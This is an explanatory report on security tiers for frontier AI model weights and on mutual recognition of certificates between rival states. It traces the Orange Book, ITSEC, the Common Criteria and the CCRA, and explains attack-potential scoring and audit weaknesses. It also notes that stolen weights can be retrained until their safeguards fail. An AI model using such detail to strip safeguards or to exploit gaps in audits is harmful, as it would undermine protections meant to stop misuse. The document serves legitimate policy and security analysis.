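# Security tiers for AI model weights that rival states could mutually recognise

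## Model weights, security tiers and the recognition of foreign certificates

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the file that stores them and enough computing power can run the model. Governments and companies have therefore begun to guard the weights of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and several bodies have proposed graded levels of protection, called security tiers. Each tier should stop a stronger attacker than the tier below it. RAND, a US research organisation, has proposed five tiers (RAND 2024).

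A certificate is an independent body's statement that a product, site or organisation meets a stated requirement, such as a security tier. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which states accept each other's certificates without repeating the evaluation. A group of governments already does this for the security of IT products under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Mutual recognition is harder for model weights because the states with the most to protect include rivals, which have reason to suspect each other of wanting to steal the weights.

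### Theft of weights and misuse of a service

Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning its structure before training. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The size of the file helps the defender. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so copying them out of a building is slower and easier to notice than carrying off a design idea in an engineer's head. Most work with a model also does not require reading the whole file, so a developer can put it behind interfaces that return answers without releasing the weights.

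When people send harmful requests to a company's service, the company can filter them, watch for abuse, close accounts and repair a flaw for every user at once. None of these controls apply to a stolen copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, compares stolen weights to weights that a developer has deliberately published. Whoever holds them can retrain the model on harmful examples until its safeguards fail, and nobody can recall the copies. A thief is also free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards caution. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda, adds that a thief could redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. One state's failure to protect its weights could therefore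 put the model in the hands of people no government had anticipated.

In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, copying some of its abilities without taking the weights. The OECD incident monitor entry *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) reports that US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of doing this systematically. Securing the data centre does little to prevent distillation, because the copying happens through the service that the developer offers to customers. A certificate that covers only the protection of the weights would therefore not address the US complaint.

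It is unclear how often thieves have taken model weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, such as by getting into Microsoft's email systems. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their time, citing models from Meta and Mistral. The two findings are compatible, since a leak need not involve a break-in. But the absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a victim may never learn of the loss or may prefer not to announce it.

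Protection varies considerably between companies. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to withstanding cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders, that others have made no public commitment on security, and that AI data centres may be unable to hold off the best-resourced attackers. In December 2026 security reviews placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Better security requires investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. Companies could make some improvements quickly, but securing the hardware supply and the facilities would probably take years. Private firms also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold.

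### The chain behind a certificate

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well a company protects its model weights. RAND notes that a company's security team knows much that it cannot responsibly publish. Governments still need some shared understanding of how much security the team's measures provide. Certification allows an independent examiner to review the confidential evidence and publish only the result.

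*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that conformity assessment begins with a standard, which states the requirements. A performance standard for a water pipe gives the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a test for it, whereas a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible, because they leave the manufacturer free to find a better pipe. A performance standard for weights would require that a given class of attacker fail to copy them. A foreign government wants that assurance, but it is very hard to test at the upper tiers, since no laboratory can reproduce a major intelligence service's full operation on request. A design standard, which would list required measures, is easier to check but less informative. The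 scope of the standard also matters. Carnahan and Phelps observe that a standard covering only the cord is not enough to make a coffee pot safe. Similarly, a tier that covers the data centre is not enough to protect the weights if it leaves out the engineers who can log in from elsewhere.

An evaluation laboratory then gathers evidence, which may involve testing equipment, inspecting an installation or auditing records. The laboratory reports its findings but does not attest that the object meets the standard. A certification body reviews the findings, decides whether they suffice and, if they do, issues the certificate. It may also repeat some of the checks to keep the certificate valid, a process called surveillance.

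An accreditation body examines laboratories and certification bodies and attests that they are competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also examine one another. A2LA, an American accreditation body, describes visits of a week or more by representatives of its peers. Their report goes to a panel drawn from other accreditation bodies, which votes on whether to admit the body under review to a recognition agreement. The recognising state, which has usually met none of the people involved, decides whether to rely on the certificate. If it doubts the accreditation body, it has little reason to trust the laboratory, however good the laboratory's work.

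A company can skip most of the chain by declaring that it meets the standard. Carnahan and Phelps call this a supplier's declaration of conformity, and say it generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where authorities can punish the supplier or pull the product from the market. It suits model weights poorly, because their theft could do great harm and authorities cannot recall stolen copies.

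### What the recognising state accepts

A state can rely on foreign work to different degrees. It can accept a test result and decide for itself whether the result is good enough. It can accept a certificate, adopting the foreign body's decision along with its evidence. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement (CCRA), for example, aim to let buyers use certified products "without the need for further evaluation". Or a state can declare a foreign rule book equivalent to its own, so that compliance with the foreign rules counts as compliance at home even though the two texts differ.

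The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers the recognition of both foreign assessment results and foreign regulations. Members must accept the results of one another's assessment procedures whenever possible, but only if they are satisfied that those procedures give assurance equivalent to their own. They may first ask for consultations about the competence of the foreign bodies, with accreditation as one indication of it, and may limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting state has designated. The duty is weaker for foreign regulations, which members must give "positive consideration" to treating as equivalent. The preamble also preserves each country's right to protect its essential security, which a government could cite if it rejected a rival's certificate on security grounds. Because the agreement concerns traded products, it probably would not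 cover security at a foreign data centre, but its categories are still useful.

Carnahan and Phelps distinguish two legal forms of mutual recognition. A mutual recognition agreement is a treaty-like commitment between governments, usually with a regulator directly involved. A mutual recognition arrangement can be less formal, and the participating organisations, public or private, work out the procedures among themselves. Rival states could in principle use either, but a government seems very unlikely to leave the protection of its most capable models to an arrangement between private laboratories.

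Forms of recognition that require less trust in the other state require more disclosure from it. Accepting a test result requires the least trust in foreign judgement, because the recognising state does the judging, but that state has to read the detailed report. Accepting a certificate requires less disclosure and more trust. A declaration of equivalence might involve no evidence about any particular site, and it relies on confidence that the other government will enforce its rules on its own companies. Trading partners can choose among these options according to cost, but rivals will find both the disclosure at one end of the range and the trust at the other unattractive.

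### What the certificate covers

What is certified matters as much as the form of acceptance. Product certification works best for mass-produced goods, because a laboratory can test samples and buyers can infer something about the rest. Inspection of a site supports a narrower conclusion, generally limited to what the inspectors saw, and depends more on professional judgement. Certification of a company usually covers its management system, the policies and procedures by which it runs its affairs. ISO 27001 is the international standard for such systems in information security. A2LA cautions that audits of management systems do not normally assess technical competence, so a company might have excellent written procedures and still be poorly protected against theft. A judgement on a whole jurisdiction is broader still. The European Commission makes one when it decides that a foreign country's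 law protects personal data adequately, and companies there then need no separate approval.

Certifying the protection of weights is most like certifying a site together with the company that runs it. The weights are stored on particular machines in a particular building, and their safety depends on who has access, how the company vets those people and what they do when an alarm goes off. Some components, such as chips and access devices, are ordinary products that a laboratory could test once, with the result applying wherever the same product is used. *AI Security Priorities* discusses hardware that would enforce the protection of weights directly. If such hardware proved reliable, certification could rely more on product testing, which existing recognition arrangements handle best. For now, it has to rely heavily on site audits, which inspect the place and its procedures.

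If a developer keeps copies of a model's weights in four data centres, the weights are only as safe as the least secure centre, so a certificate for one building is little evidence that the model is secure. Hiring people, replacing software or moving equipment can also invalidate the auditors' findings. Even a site that never changed could fall below its tier, because attackers improve.

### Certificates between rivals

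Ordinary arrangements for recognising foreign certificates guard mainly against incompetence, inconsistency and testing laboratories that want to please their customers. They were not designed to handle the motives that rivalry between states adds.

A state could gain from issuing a certificate that isn't deserved. It could open a foreign market to its companies, satisfy the terms of a licence or conceal a weakness until engineers had repaired it. Certifiers are supposed to be independent of both the supplier and the user, and a government that treats its leading AI developer as a strategic asset is not obviously independent of it. When the weights are its own, a state has a reason not to overrate its defences, because doing so may leave its models open to theft. That reason largely disappears when the weights on its soil are foreign. The state would then have to certify that they are protected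 against, among others, its own intelligence services.

The recognising state may be the one most likely to steal the weights. In normal trade, it represents the buyer, who loses if the certificate is wrong. A rival state might instead benefit from the error. If its hackers already had a way into a certified site, accepting the certificate would do it no harm, while refusing might reveal that access. Honest low ratings are also a problem, because the rival can learn from them which developers it could breach. A top-tier rating implies that the most capable states would fail to get in, and the recognising state may know better than the laboratory whether that is true.

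In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it, and often no arrangement does both. They find this trade-off in cases as different as Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War and great-power competition between the world wars. An essay in War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI agreements, where the access needed to verify compliance can also expose vulnerabilities that a rival could exploit later. The essay draws methods from arms control but warns against a closer parallel, because some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity, and a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

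The trade-off between secrecy and credibility is probably sharper for model weights than for most arms. A missile count reveals only the number of missiles, but a convincing report on a data centre's security describes how the defences work, which attacks the examiners tried and where they came closest to succeeding. An attacker would want nearly the same information. Removing it makes the report safer to share but less convincing.

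### Uses of recognition

How much these difficulties matter depends on what a government wants from the certificate. One possible use is hosting a model abroad. A developer may want to run its model in another country, close to customers or cheap electricity, and its home government could accept a local certificate for the data centre instead of sending its own auditors. This is the most demanding use between rivals, because the certifying state physically controls the building and a mistake would lose the weights for good.

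Recognition could also help a company meet a licence condition. A government that controls exports of advanced chips or model weights might require the recipient to hold a certain tier, and would then have to decide whose certificates to accept. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public and that controls work only at the right chokepoints. A security condition must likewise apply before the weights are transferred, because revoking the licence afterwards would not recover the copies.

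The remaining use is assurance under an agreement. Two rivals might each promise to keep dangerous models away from criminal groups or states outside the deal, and each would want grounds for believing that the other's weights were safe from those outsiders. Their interests partly coincide because both would suffer if a third party stole a model, so the certifying state has some reason to rate its sites honestly. It also need not claim that a site would keep out the recognising state. Sharing the evidence would still be a problem, since a description of defences good enough to stop a criminal gang would be useful to an intelligence service.

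## How security came to be graded: from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria, 1983 to 1999

The first widely used grades of computer security came from the US Department of Defense, which wanted to buy commercial computers and trust them with classified information. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how US strategy moved from paying for research and special systems to evaluating products that companies already sold. In 1983 the department's Computer Security Center published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. A revised edition became a mandatory military standard in December 1985.

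### One scale for one buyer

The Orange Book has seven classes, which from lowest to highest are D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. The Department of Defense (1985) reserved D for systems that failed to earn a higher class. A C1 system keeps users' data apart, and a C2 system adds individual logins and an audit log so that administrators can trace actions to people. In both classes, users decide who else may read their files. From B1 upwards, the system labels data by sensitivity and enforces rules that users cannot override. Someone without clearance cannot open a secret file even if its owner wants to share it. B2 requires a formal model of these rules and attention to covert channels, which are indirect ways for a program to leak information. In B3, the security-critical part of the system must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. A1 has the same features as B3, but the developer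 must also use mathematical methods of specification and verification to show that the design enforces the rules.

Moving up the scale could therefore mean more features, more checking or both. The testers' workload grew too. For division C, a team of at least two people had to devise at least five tests of its own and spend at least 20 hours at the machine. For division A, a team of at least three had to devise 25 tests, and each member had to spend at least 50 hours at the machine. Testing was to last one to three months for division C and three to six months for division A.

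A single scale suited the US military, which already ranked its secrets by sensitivity and its people by clearance. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) introduced a risk index, the gap between the lowest clearance among a system's users and the highest sensitivity of its data. Officials could use the index to look up the minimum class a system needed. The Center wrote the criteria, carried out the evaluations and belonged to the main customer, so it had little need to convince outsiders that a rating was right. It published its evaluation reports but shared details of vulnerabilities only with the vendor and with US officials who needed to know, so a foreign government could see a product's grade but not the evidence about its weaknesses.

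The scale fitted other buyers less well. According to the US National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), many commercial users cared about integrity, meaning protection against improper changes to data, but vendors earned no credit for adding it. A government-funded project called LOCK aimed to surpass A1, but the scale had no higher class. Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, also recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its classes explicitly concerned standalone computers. By 1991 many of the rated machines were going to be networked, yet none of the evaluations had covered network software, and installing it formally voided the rating.

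### Separating features from checking

The US evaluators did not accept products from foreign vendors. The National Research Council thought this had encouraged other countries to write their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined theirs in a 1990 draft. European officials approved a later version, the Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC, 1991), for a provisional two years of use.

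The 1990 draft gave each product a functionality class, from F1 to F10, for what it did, and a correctness level, from E0 to E6, for how well the evaluators had checked it. Classes F1 to F5 roughly matched the features of Orange Book classes C1 to B3, while F6 to F10 covered matters such as integrity, availability and network security. E1 required testing, E3 required that evaluators be given the detailed design and source code, and E6 required formal models. A B3 product and an A1 product would both have the features of F5, but the B3 product would be rated E5 and the A1 product E6 because of the difference in checking.

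The 1991 version of the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* also separated effectiveness from correctness. Effectiveness meant that the security functions suited their purpose, worked together and were strong enough, and correctness meant that the developer had built them properly. A developer can build a security function exactly to specification and still leave it too weak.

Separate ratings allowed a vendor to combine sophisticated access controls with no audit log, which the Orange Book's fixed classes would have prevented. Evaluators would also see fewer products with the same combination of features, and so gain less experience they could reuse. The National Research Council nevertheless recommended that the United States move some way towards the European approach, because fixed classes were hard to update.

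With two sets of criteria in use, governments had to consider whether to accept each other's ratings. Converting the ratings was easier than trusting foreign evaluators. Any Orange Book rating had an ITSEC equivalent, although converting an ITSEC rating to an Orange Book one could underrate a product. Staff at the National Computer Security Center, as the Center had become, and at the National Security Agency told the council that reciprocity might be feasible at about B1 and below, but not above. The council attributed this partly to the subjectivity of ratings and perhaps to reluctance to rely on outsiders for systems that separated levels of classified data. Governments later treated Common Criteria certificates similarly, lowering the grades that they would recognise automatically.

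Work on a shared standard began soon afterwards. The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* list an editorial board with members from the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, whose task was to align the American, Canadian and European criteria. This work produced the Common Criteria, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. It kept ITSEC's separation of features from checking.

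### A Common Criteria evaluation step by step

The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) is the current manual for evaluators. Some of its terms are newer than the 1999 standard, but the main steps are similar.

The developer and the laboratory first settle the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, or part of a product, to be examined. The developer then writes a security target, which describes the threats, the assumptions about where the product will operate, the security functions and the depth of checking the developer wants. Buyers or vendors can also agree on a protection profile, a shared statement of requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. A security target that conforms to a profile is easier to compare with others, which restores some of the convenience of fixed classes.

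The laboratory checks the security target and then the evidence for it. Evaluators read the specifications and design documents, check the user instructions, and test the product. They may also visit the developer's premises to see whether staff follow the written procedures. One item in a sample checklist for such a visit is whether the fence is strong and high enough to prevent easy intrusion. The sample answer is that the evaluators considered it sufficiently strong and high, with no measurement that a foreign reader could use to check their judgement.

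Evaluators then carry out the vulnerability analysis. At the lowest levels, they search public sources for known weaknesses. At higher levels, they study the design evidence for new ones and try to exploit what they find. The laboratory records its findings in a technical report for the certification body. National schemes that follow the same methodology can still work differently, because each decides several matters for itself, including how to verify its evaluators' competence, how to treat cryptography and which methods of vulnerability analysis to accept.

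The depth of checking is usually expressed as an evaluation assurance level (EAL). Each EAL includes one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, labelled AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| Level | Standard's description | Vulnerability analysis | Attack potential resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
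| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

A higher EAL means that evaluators checked the developer's claims more thoroughly, not that the developer claimed more. Suppose one firewall has an EAL4 certificate for filtering traffic, but its remote administration feature was outside the target of evaluation. Another has an EAL2 certificate that covers both functions. An attacker who comes in through remote administration may find the EAL4 firewall easier to breach. Evaluators can also dismiss a weakness if the assumed surroundings, such as a guarded room, would prevent anyone from exploiting it, but a buyer without a guarded room does not get that protection.

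Even identical products can receive different ratings. The National Research Council imagined two products, one developed by cleared staff in a secure building with extensive documentation, and the other by people without clearance, a secure building or such documentation. The second might be just as secure, but an evaluator would have less reason to believe that it was.

The EAL is still some evidence of strength, since the higher levels require resistance to stronger attackers. Developers can also raise the level of vulnerability analysis alone. Smart-card makers commonly combine a middling EAL with AVA_VAN.5, because card buyers care most about attacks.

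### How evaluators score an attack

The methodology measures attackers by attack potential, the effort an attack requires. Evaluators add up points for five factors. Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general technical skill, while knowledge of the product means information specific to it, from public documents to secrets that only a few people in the company know. The window of opportunity reflects how much access the attacker needs and how likely that access is to lead to detection. Equipment ranges from ordinary tools to specially built devices.

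| Factor | Points in the 2022 methodology, revision 1 |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
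| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, so the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Factors can substitute for one another, as when better equipment saves time, and evaluators use the combination that demands less of the attacker. They give no separate points for motivation. The methodology treats it as a guide to how much skill and money an attacker would commit, which evaluators score directly.

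The easiest successful attack determines a product's result, even if the product resists a hundred harder attacks.

| Points for the cheapest successful attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

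The methodology includes an example in which an attacker guesses a four-digit number at an unguarded terminal. The digits must all differ, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, and a ban on sequences such as 7654 removes 14 of them. The terminal locks after six failures, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker who stops at five each time can make 60 attempts an hour. Finding the number takes about 42 hours on average. A layman with standard equipment can do it, and the methodology rates the attack at 1 point, for elapsed time. Its own table gives 2, because the "easy" access assumed in the example adds another point. The product fails either way, but nearer a threshold a one-point error could change the grade.

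Smart cards have their own table for scoring attacks. CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, said that one aim of the work behind it was to make results comparable, and noted that attacks on cards develop quickly and that powerful ones are not necessarily costly. Under version 3.2.1 of the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), evaluators score each attack once for identification, the work of developing it the first time, and once for exploitation, the work of repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions. They then add the two scores. A total of 16 to 20 means the card resists a Basic attacker, 21 to 24 an Enhanced-Basic one, 25 to 30 a Moderate one, and 31 or more a High one.

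Suppose that, to extract a secret key from a payment card, an expert needs six weeks, documents that the manufacturer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, fewer than ten cards and a specialised laser workstation. A proficient person with the expert's instructions could repeat the attack on another card in four days, using the same type of workstation. The table below shows this attack's scores on the card scale and, for comparison, on the general one.

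| Factor | General table | Cards: identification | Cards: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The card total is 25 points, so the card resists a Moderate attacker and meets AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5. The general table gives 20 points and the same result. The two totals are not comparable, because 25 points on the general table would have been enough for AVA_VAN.5. A certificate that reported only the points would mislead anyone who used the wrong table.

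The result also depends on judgement, and honest evaluators could place the same card at any of three levels. A laboratory that thought the expert could develop the attack in three weeks would give 23 points on the card table and 17 on the general one, and the card would drop to AVA_VAN.3. A laboratory that classified the documents as sensitive and the workstation as bespoke would give 31 and 27, enough for AVA_VAN.5 on both tables.

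The card supplement narrows this range. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is normally standard, equipment up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. The developer can challenge the laboratory's scores, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree. Certification bodies also hold detailed attack descriptions and reference ratings, which they do not publish in the supplement. These measures work best among bodies that cooperate closely. The Joint Interpretation Library defines a "trusted system" as a group of certification bodies and recognised laboratories in which the certification bodies all trust each other. It does not count sharing a product's secrets within such a system as making an attack easier, but rival states would not meet the condition of mutual trust.

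The method is still widely used. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) brings version 3.2.1 of the card supplement into the European Union's certification scheme, and PSA Certified (2025), a scheme for chip security, also scores attacks by factors such as time, expertise and knowledge. But the point values are conventions. The Common Criteria methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven" and lets authorities adjust them for particular technologies. The card table needs regular revision as tools become cheaper. Once certification bodies consider a new attack mature, evaluators stop giving points for the effort of inventing it, so an unchanged card can score lower at its next evaluation.

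The top of the scale is also fairly low. On the general table, an attack that takes one expert seven months with standard equipment, public information and unlimited access scores 25 points (19 for time and 6 for expertise), which is Beyond High. An intelligence service could easily pay for such an attack, yet a product that falls to it can still earn AVA_VAN.5. The card table is stricter and would not give the product the highest rating. RAND's attacker classes for model weights go further, up to the operations of the most capable states.

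### Three ways to define a grade

Security tiers can rank a product or site by the controls in place, the depth of checking or the attacker that the defences resist. A Common Criteria certificate contains some of each, but the headline grade usually depends mainly on one. The choice of basis affects how much of the evaluation a foreign assessor could repeat.

A list of required controls is a design standard, which is easy to check but less informative. Two assessors with the same list should usually agree on whether a system keeps an audit log or requires two people to approve access. But the list goes out of date, as the Orange Book's did when computers were connected to networks.

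If the grade depends on the depth of checking, a foreign assessor can review the laboratory's records and confirm that it ran the required tests and read the required documents. Repeating the work is harder because the assessor needs the same evidence, which is more sensitive at higher grades and includes source code at EAL4. The National Research Council warned in 1991 that vendors might refuse to show foreign evaluators their designs. Under the card supplement, reviewers are expected to examine the most secret information about a chip on the developer's premises, and taking it elsewhere is considered an exceptional risk. A foreign assessor would therefore probably have the least access at the highest grades, where a mistake would matter most.

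Grading a product by the strength of attacker it can resist amounts to a performance standard, and it relies most on estimates. The card supplement suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the highest level, and evaluators have to estimate how long slower attacks would take. Foreign assessors can refute such a grade more easily than they can confirm it. A laboratory abroad can buy the product and attack it. One easy success disproves the rating, whereas months of failure may only mean that the laboratory didn't think of the right attack.

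Even that check would be difficult for model weights. An assessor can buy ten payment cards and destroy them in private, but a working data centre has no spare copy. A realistic test would be an attempted break-in at the site, which the host state would have to permit.

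## The Common Criteria recognition arrangement and its retreat to lower levels, 1998 to 2014

Governments began accepting one another's security certificates in 1998. An agreement among 11 European countries, covering certificates issued under the European criteria, ITSEC, came into force that March, according to *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*, a page from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI). The first version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) dates from the same year.

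The second version of the arrangement, Common Criteria (2000), took effect on 23 May 2000. Its members came from Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to recognise one another's certificates at levels EAL1 to EAL4, so that vendors would not have to pay for a new evaluation in every country where they wanted to sell.

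Authorising members sponsor a certification body in their own country and vouch for its certificates. Consuming members accept certificates but issue none. In 2012 Common Criteria listed 16 authorising members and 10 consuming ones. Recognition goes only one way between an authorising member and a consuming member, and two consuming members have no certificates to recognise from each other.

In 2014 the members rewrote the arrangement and cut the levels they would recognise automatically, but left most of the other rules alone. *The Spirit of the CCRA has not changed. Neither have the Disagreements* (2014), by the evaluation laboratory atsec, compares the 2000 text clause by clause with a draft of the new one and finds no substantive change to the rules on membership, entry, disputes or legal effect. Shortly before the signing, the chair of the arrangement's management committee reported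 that nobody had made significant changes to the draft, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). The 2000 text is therefore still a good guide to most of the clauses that would matter between rivals.

### Who can join and who can certify

Only government organisations can be members (Article 1). The signatories in 2000 included the signals-intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and the security arm of Britain's agency. These agencies protect their own governments' communications and also spy on foreign ones, so from the start a state recognising foreign certificates could have had an interest in foreign products being weak. None of the 18 articles deals with this conflict of interest, though the founders were mostly allies.

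The rules for certification bodies became stricter over time. The 2000 text accepted that both governmental and non-governmental bodies might certify products reliably. In 2006 the management committee adopted a policy on countries with several certification bodies or commercial ones, and the 2014 revision incorporated its substance into the arrangement. Under the revision, a country may have only one recognised certification body, which cannot be purely commercial. Testing laboratories are usually commercial, but a government has to answer for every certificate, which gives the other members someone to complain to. Between rivals, it would also be a reason for suspicion, because that government could have influenced the certificate.

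Existing members must consent unanimously before a new member can join or a certification body can have its certificates recognised (Article 9). Any member can therefore block a rival twice, first from joining and then from having its certificates recognised, and Article 9 does not require it to give a reason. A single member has less power over later decisions because the management committee takes most of them by simple majority, according to atsec, although under the 2014 text it should seek unanimity.

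### Shadow certification

Before a country can issue recognised certificates, certifiers from other members watch its certification body at work, a process called shadow certification. The CCRA Management Committee's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) is the manual for it.

The applicant offers at least two product evaluations for review and agrees to pay the visiting team's costs whether or not it succeeds. It provides its procedures in English, describes the national laws that affect its work, and declares that no law gives it or the products it certifies an unfair advantage. The other members send at least two experts, each with two years' experience as a certifier, and may also send observers. The team spends about four weeks preparing and up to two weeks on site.

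On site, the visitors follow at least one evaluation through the files. They read the security target, the laboratory's technical reports, the certifier's comments on those reports and the minutes of meetings. They check whether the certifier noticed gaps in the laboratory's evidence and made the laboratory fill them. They also check that staff are competent, that the certification body keeps its records for at least five years, and that nobody with a commercial interest in a certificate can influence it.

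The visitors do not repeat the laboratory's work. The manual leaves that check to laboratory accreditation and requires only that the certification body explain how it judges a laboratory's competence. If a laboratory will not admit the visitors, the certification body tries to hold the meeting at its own offices. It can also give them edited copies of documents it cannot share in full. Shadow certification therefore tests competence reasonably well but honesty only weakly. The applicant chooses which evaluations to offer, and a body that handled those two properly could still falsify a third.

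One rule would cause particular trouble between rivals. If security restrictions keep some visitors out of the area where the certification body works, the manual advises against letting the others in without them, because the visitors should work together. This is considerate among allies, but on a team that included a rival's inspector, it would mean that nobody saw more than the host was willing to show the rival.

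The team reports whether the applicant is compliant, conditionally compliant or non-compliant. An applicant with faults to correct has 30 days to propose remedies and six months to carry them out. The management committee then holds a 75-day ballot. Approval must be unanimous, so one government can block a certification body that has passed every technical check.

The test also became easier in 2014. Applicants previously had to show their work on products at EAL3 or EAL4. They can now offer two products at EAL2, or two that follow a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that governments, vendors and laboratories write together for one type of product. The atsec comparison called two EAL2 products "a very low barrier" for a body that might later have to certify against more demanding profiles.

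Existing certification bodies undergo a similar review, called a voluntary periodic assessment, at least every five years (Article 6). Since 2014, each assessment has been expected to cover at least two products. Since June 2019, certificates more than five years old have moved to an archive unless the certification body extends them. A data centre changes far more than a finished product, so five years would be a long interval for one.

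### Exceptions, disputes and legal force

Article 3 gives members two grounds for declining a certificate. The first is that recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law. This ground is wider than it looks, because a government can usually change its own law. Under the 2014 text, members who use the exception are to follow the arrangement's rules on informing one another of legal changes, but the text does not stop them from making those changes.

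The second ground lets a member decline a certificate for a product that would protect classified information, or information with a similar official marking, but "in respect of that application only". A government could accept a foreign certificate for a firewall in its tax office and reject the same certificate for one in its military network. The arrangement also leaves governments free to make separate agreements for sensitive systems, and the 2014 revision added a reference to users' strategic needs. A government that treated frontier model weights as a strategic asset would probably put them in one of these categories. The recognition that the CCRA promises would then not extend to the systems that a tier scheme for weights would have to cover.

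Under Article 11, members in a dispute first negotiate. If that fails, they take the matter to the management committee, which documents its findings. If they still disagree, any member may stop recognising the affected certificates and notify the committee. This helps states that do not trust each other, because a dispute over one laboratory need not end the whole arrangement. But a member can stop recognising certificates without persuading an arbitrator or a majority that its doubts are sound, so other members may be unable to tell whether its objection is technical or political.

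Any member may leave by notifying the others in writing (Article 16), but none of the 18 articles provides for expelling one. A government that admits a friendly state and later falls out with it can refuse that state's certificates under Article 11, but it cannot easily remove the state from the committee.

The arrangement is not legally binding (Article 18). Members agree not to enforce it in any court, and a certificate carries no warranty from the government that authorised it or the one that recognised it, so a buyer whose foreign-certified firewall fails has no claim against either. This weakness probably helped the arrangement grow, because a wary state could join without owing anyone compensation or giving up the right to refuse a certificate for a system it cared about.

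### Why the members cut recognition to EAL2

By 2010 the Common Criteria had a mixed record even in the United States. Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010) reports that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to use evaluated products for classified information, while civilian agencies showed little interest. The US government, vendors and the other members of the arrangement were all re-examining the Common Criteria.

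The CCRA management committee met in Paris in September 2012 and agreed on a new direction. Its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that every member supported collaborative protection profiles, which the committee expected to make results more repeatable and comparable. Without such a profile, members would recognise certificates only up to EAL2. Two unnamed members objected to that limit.

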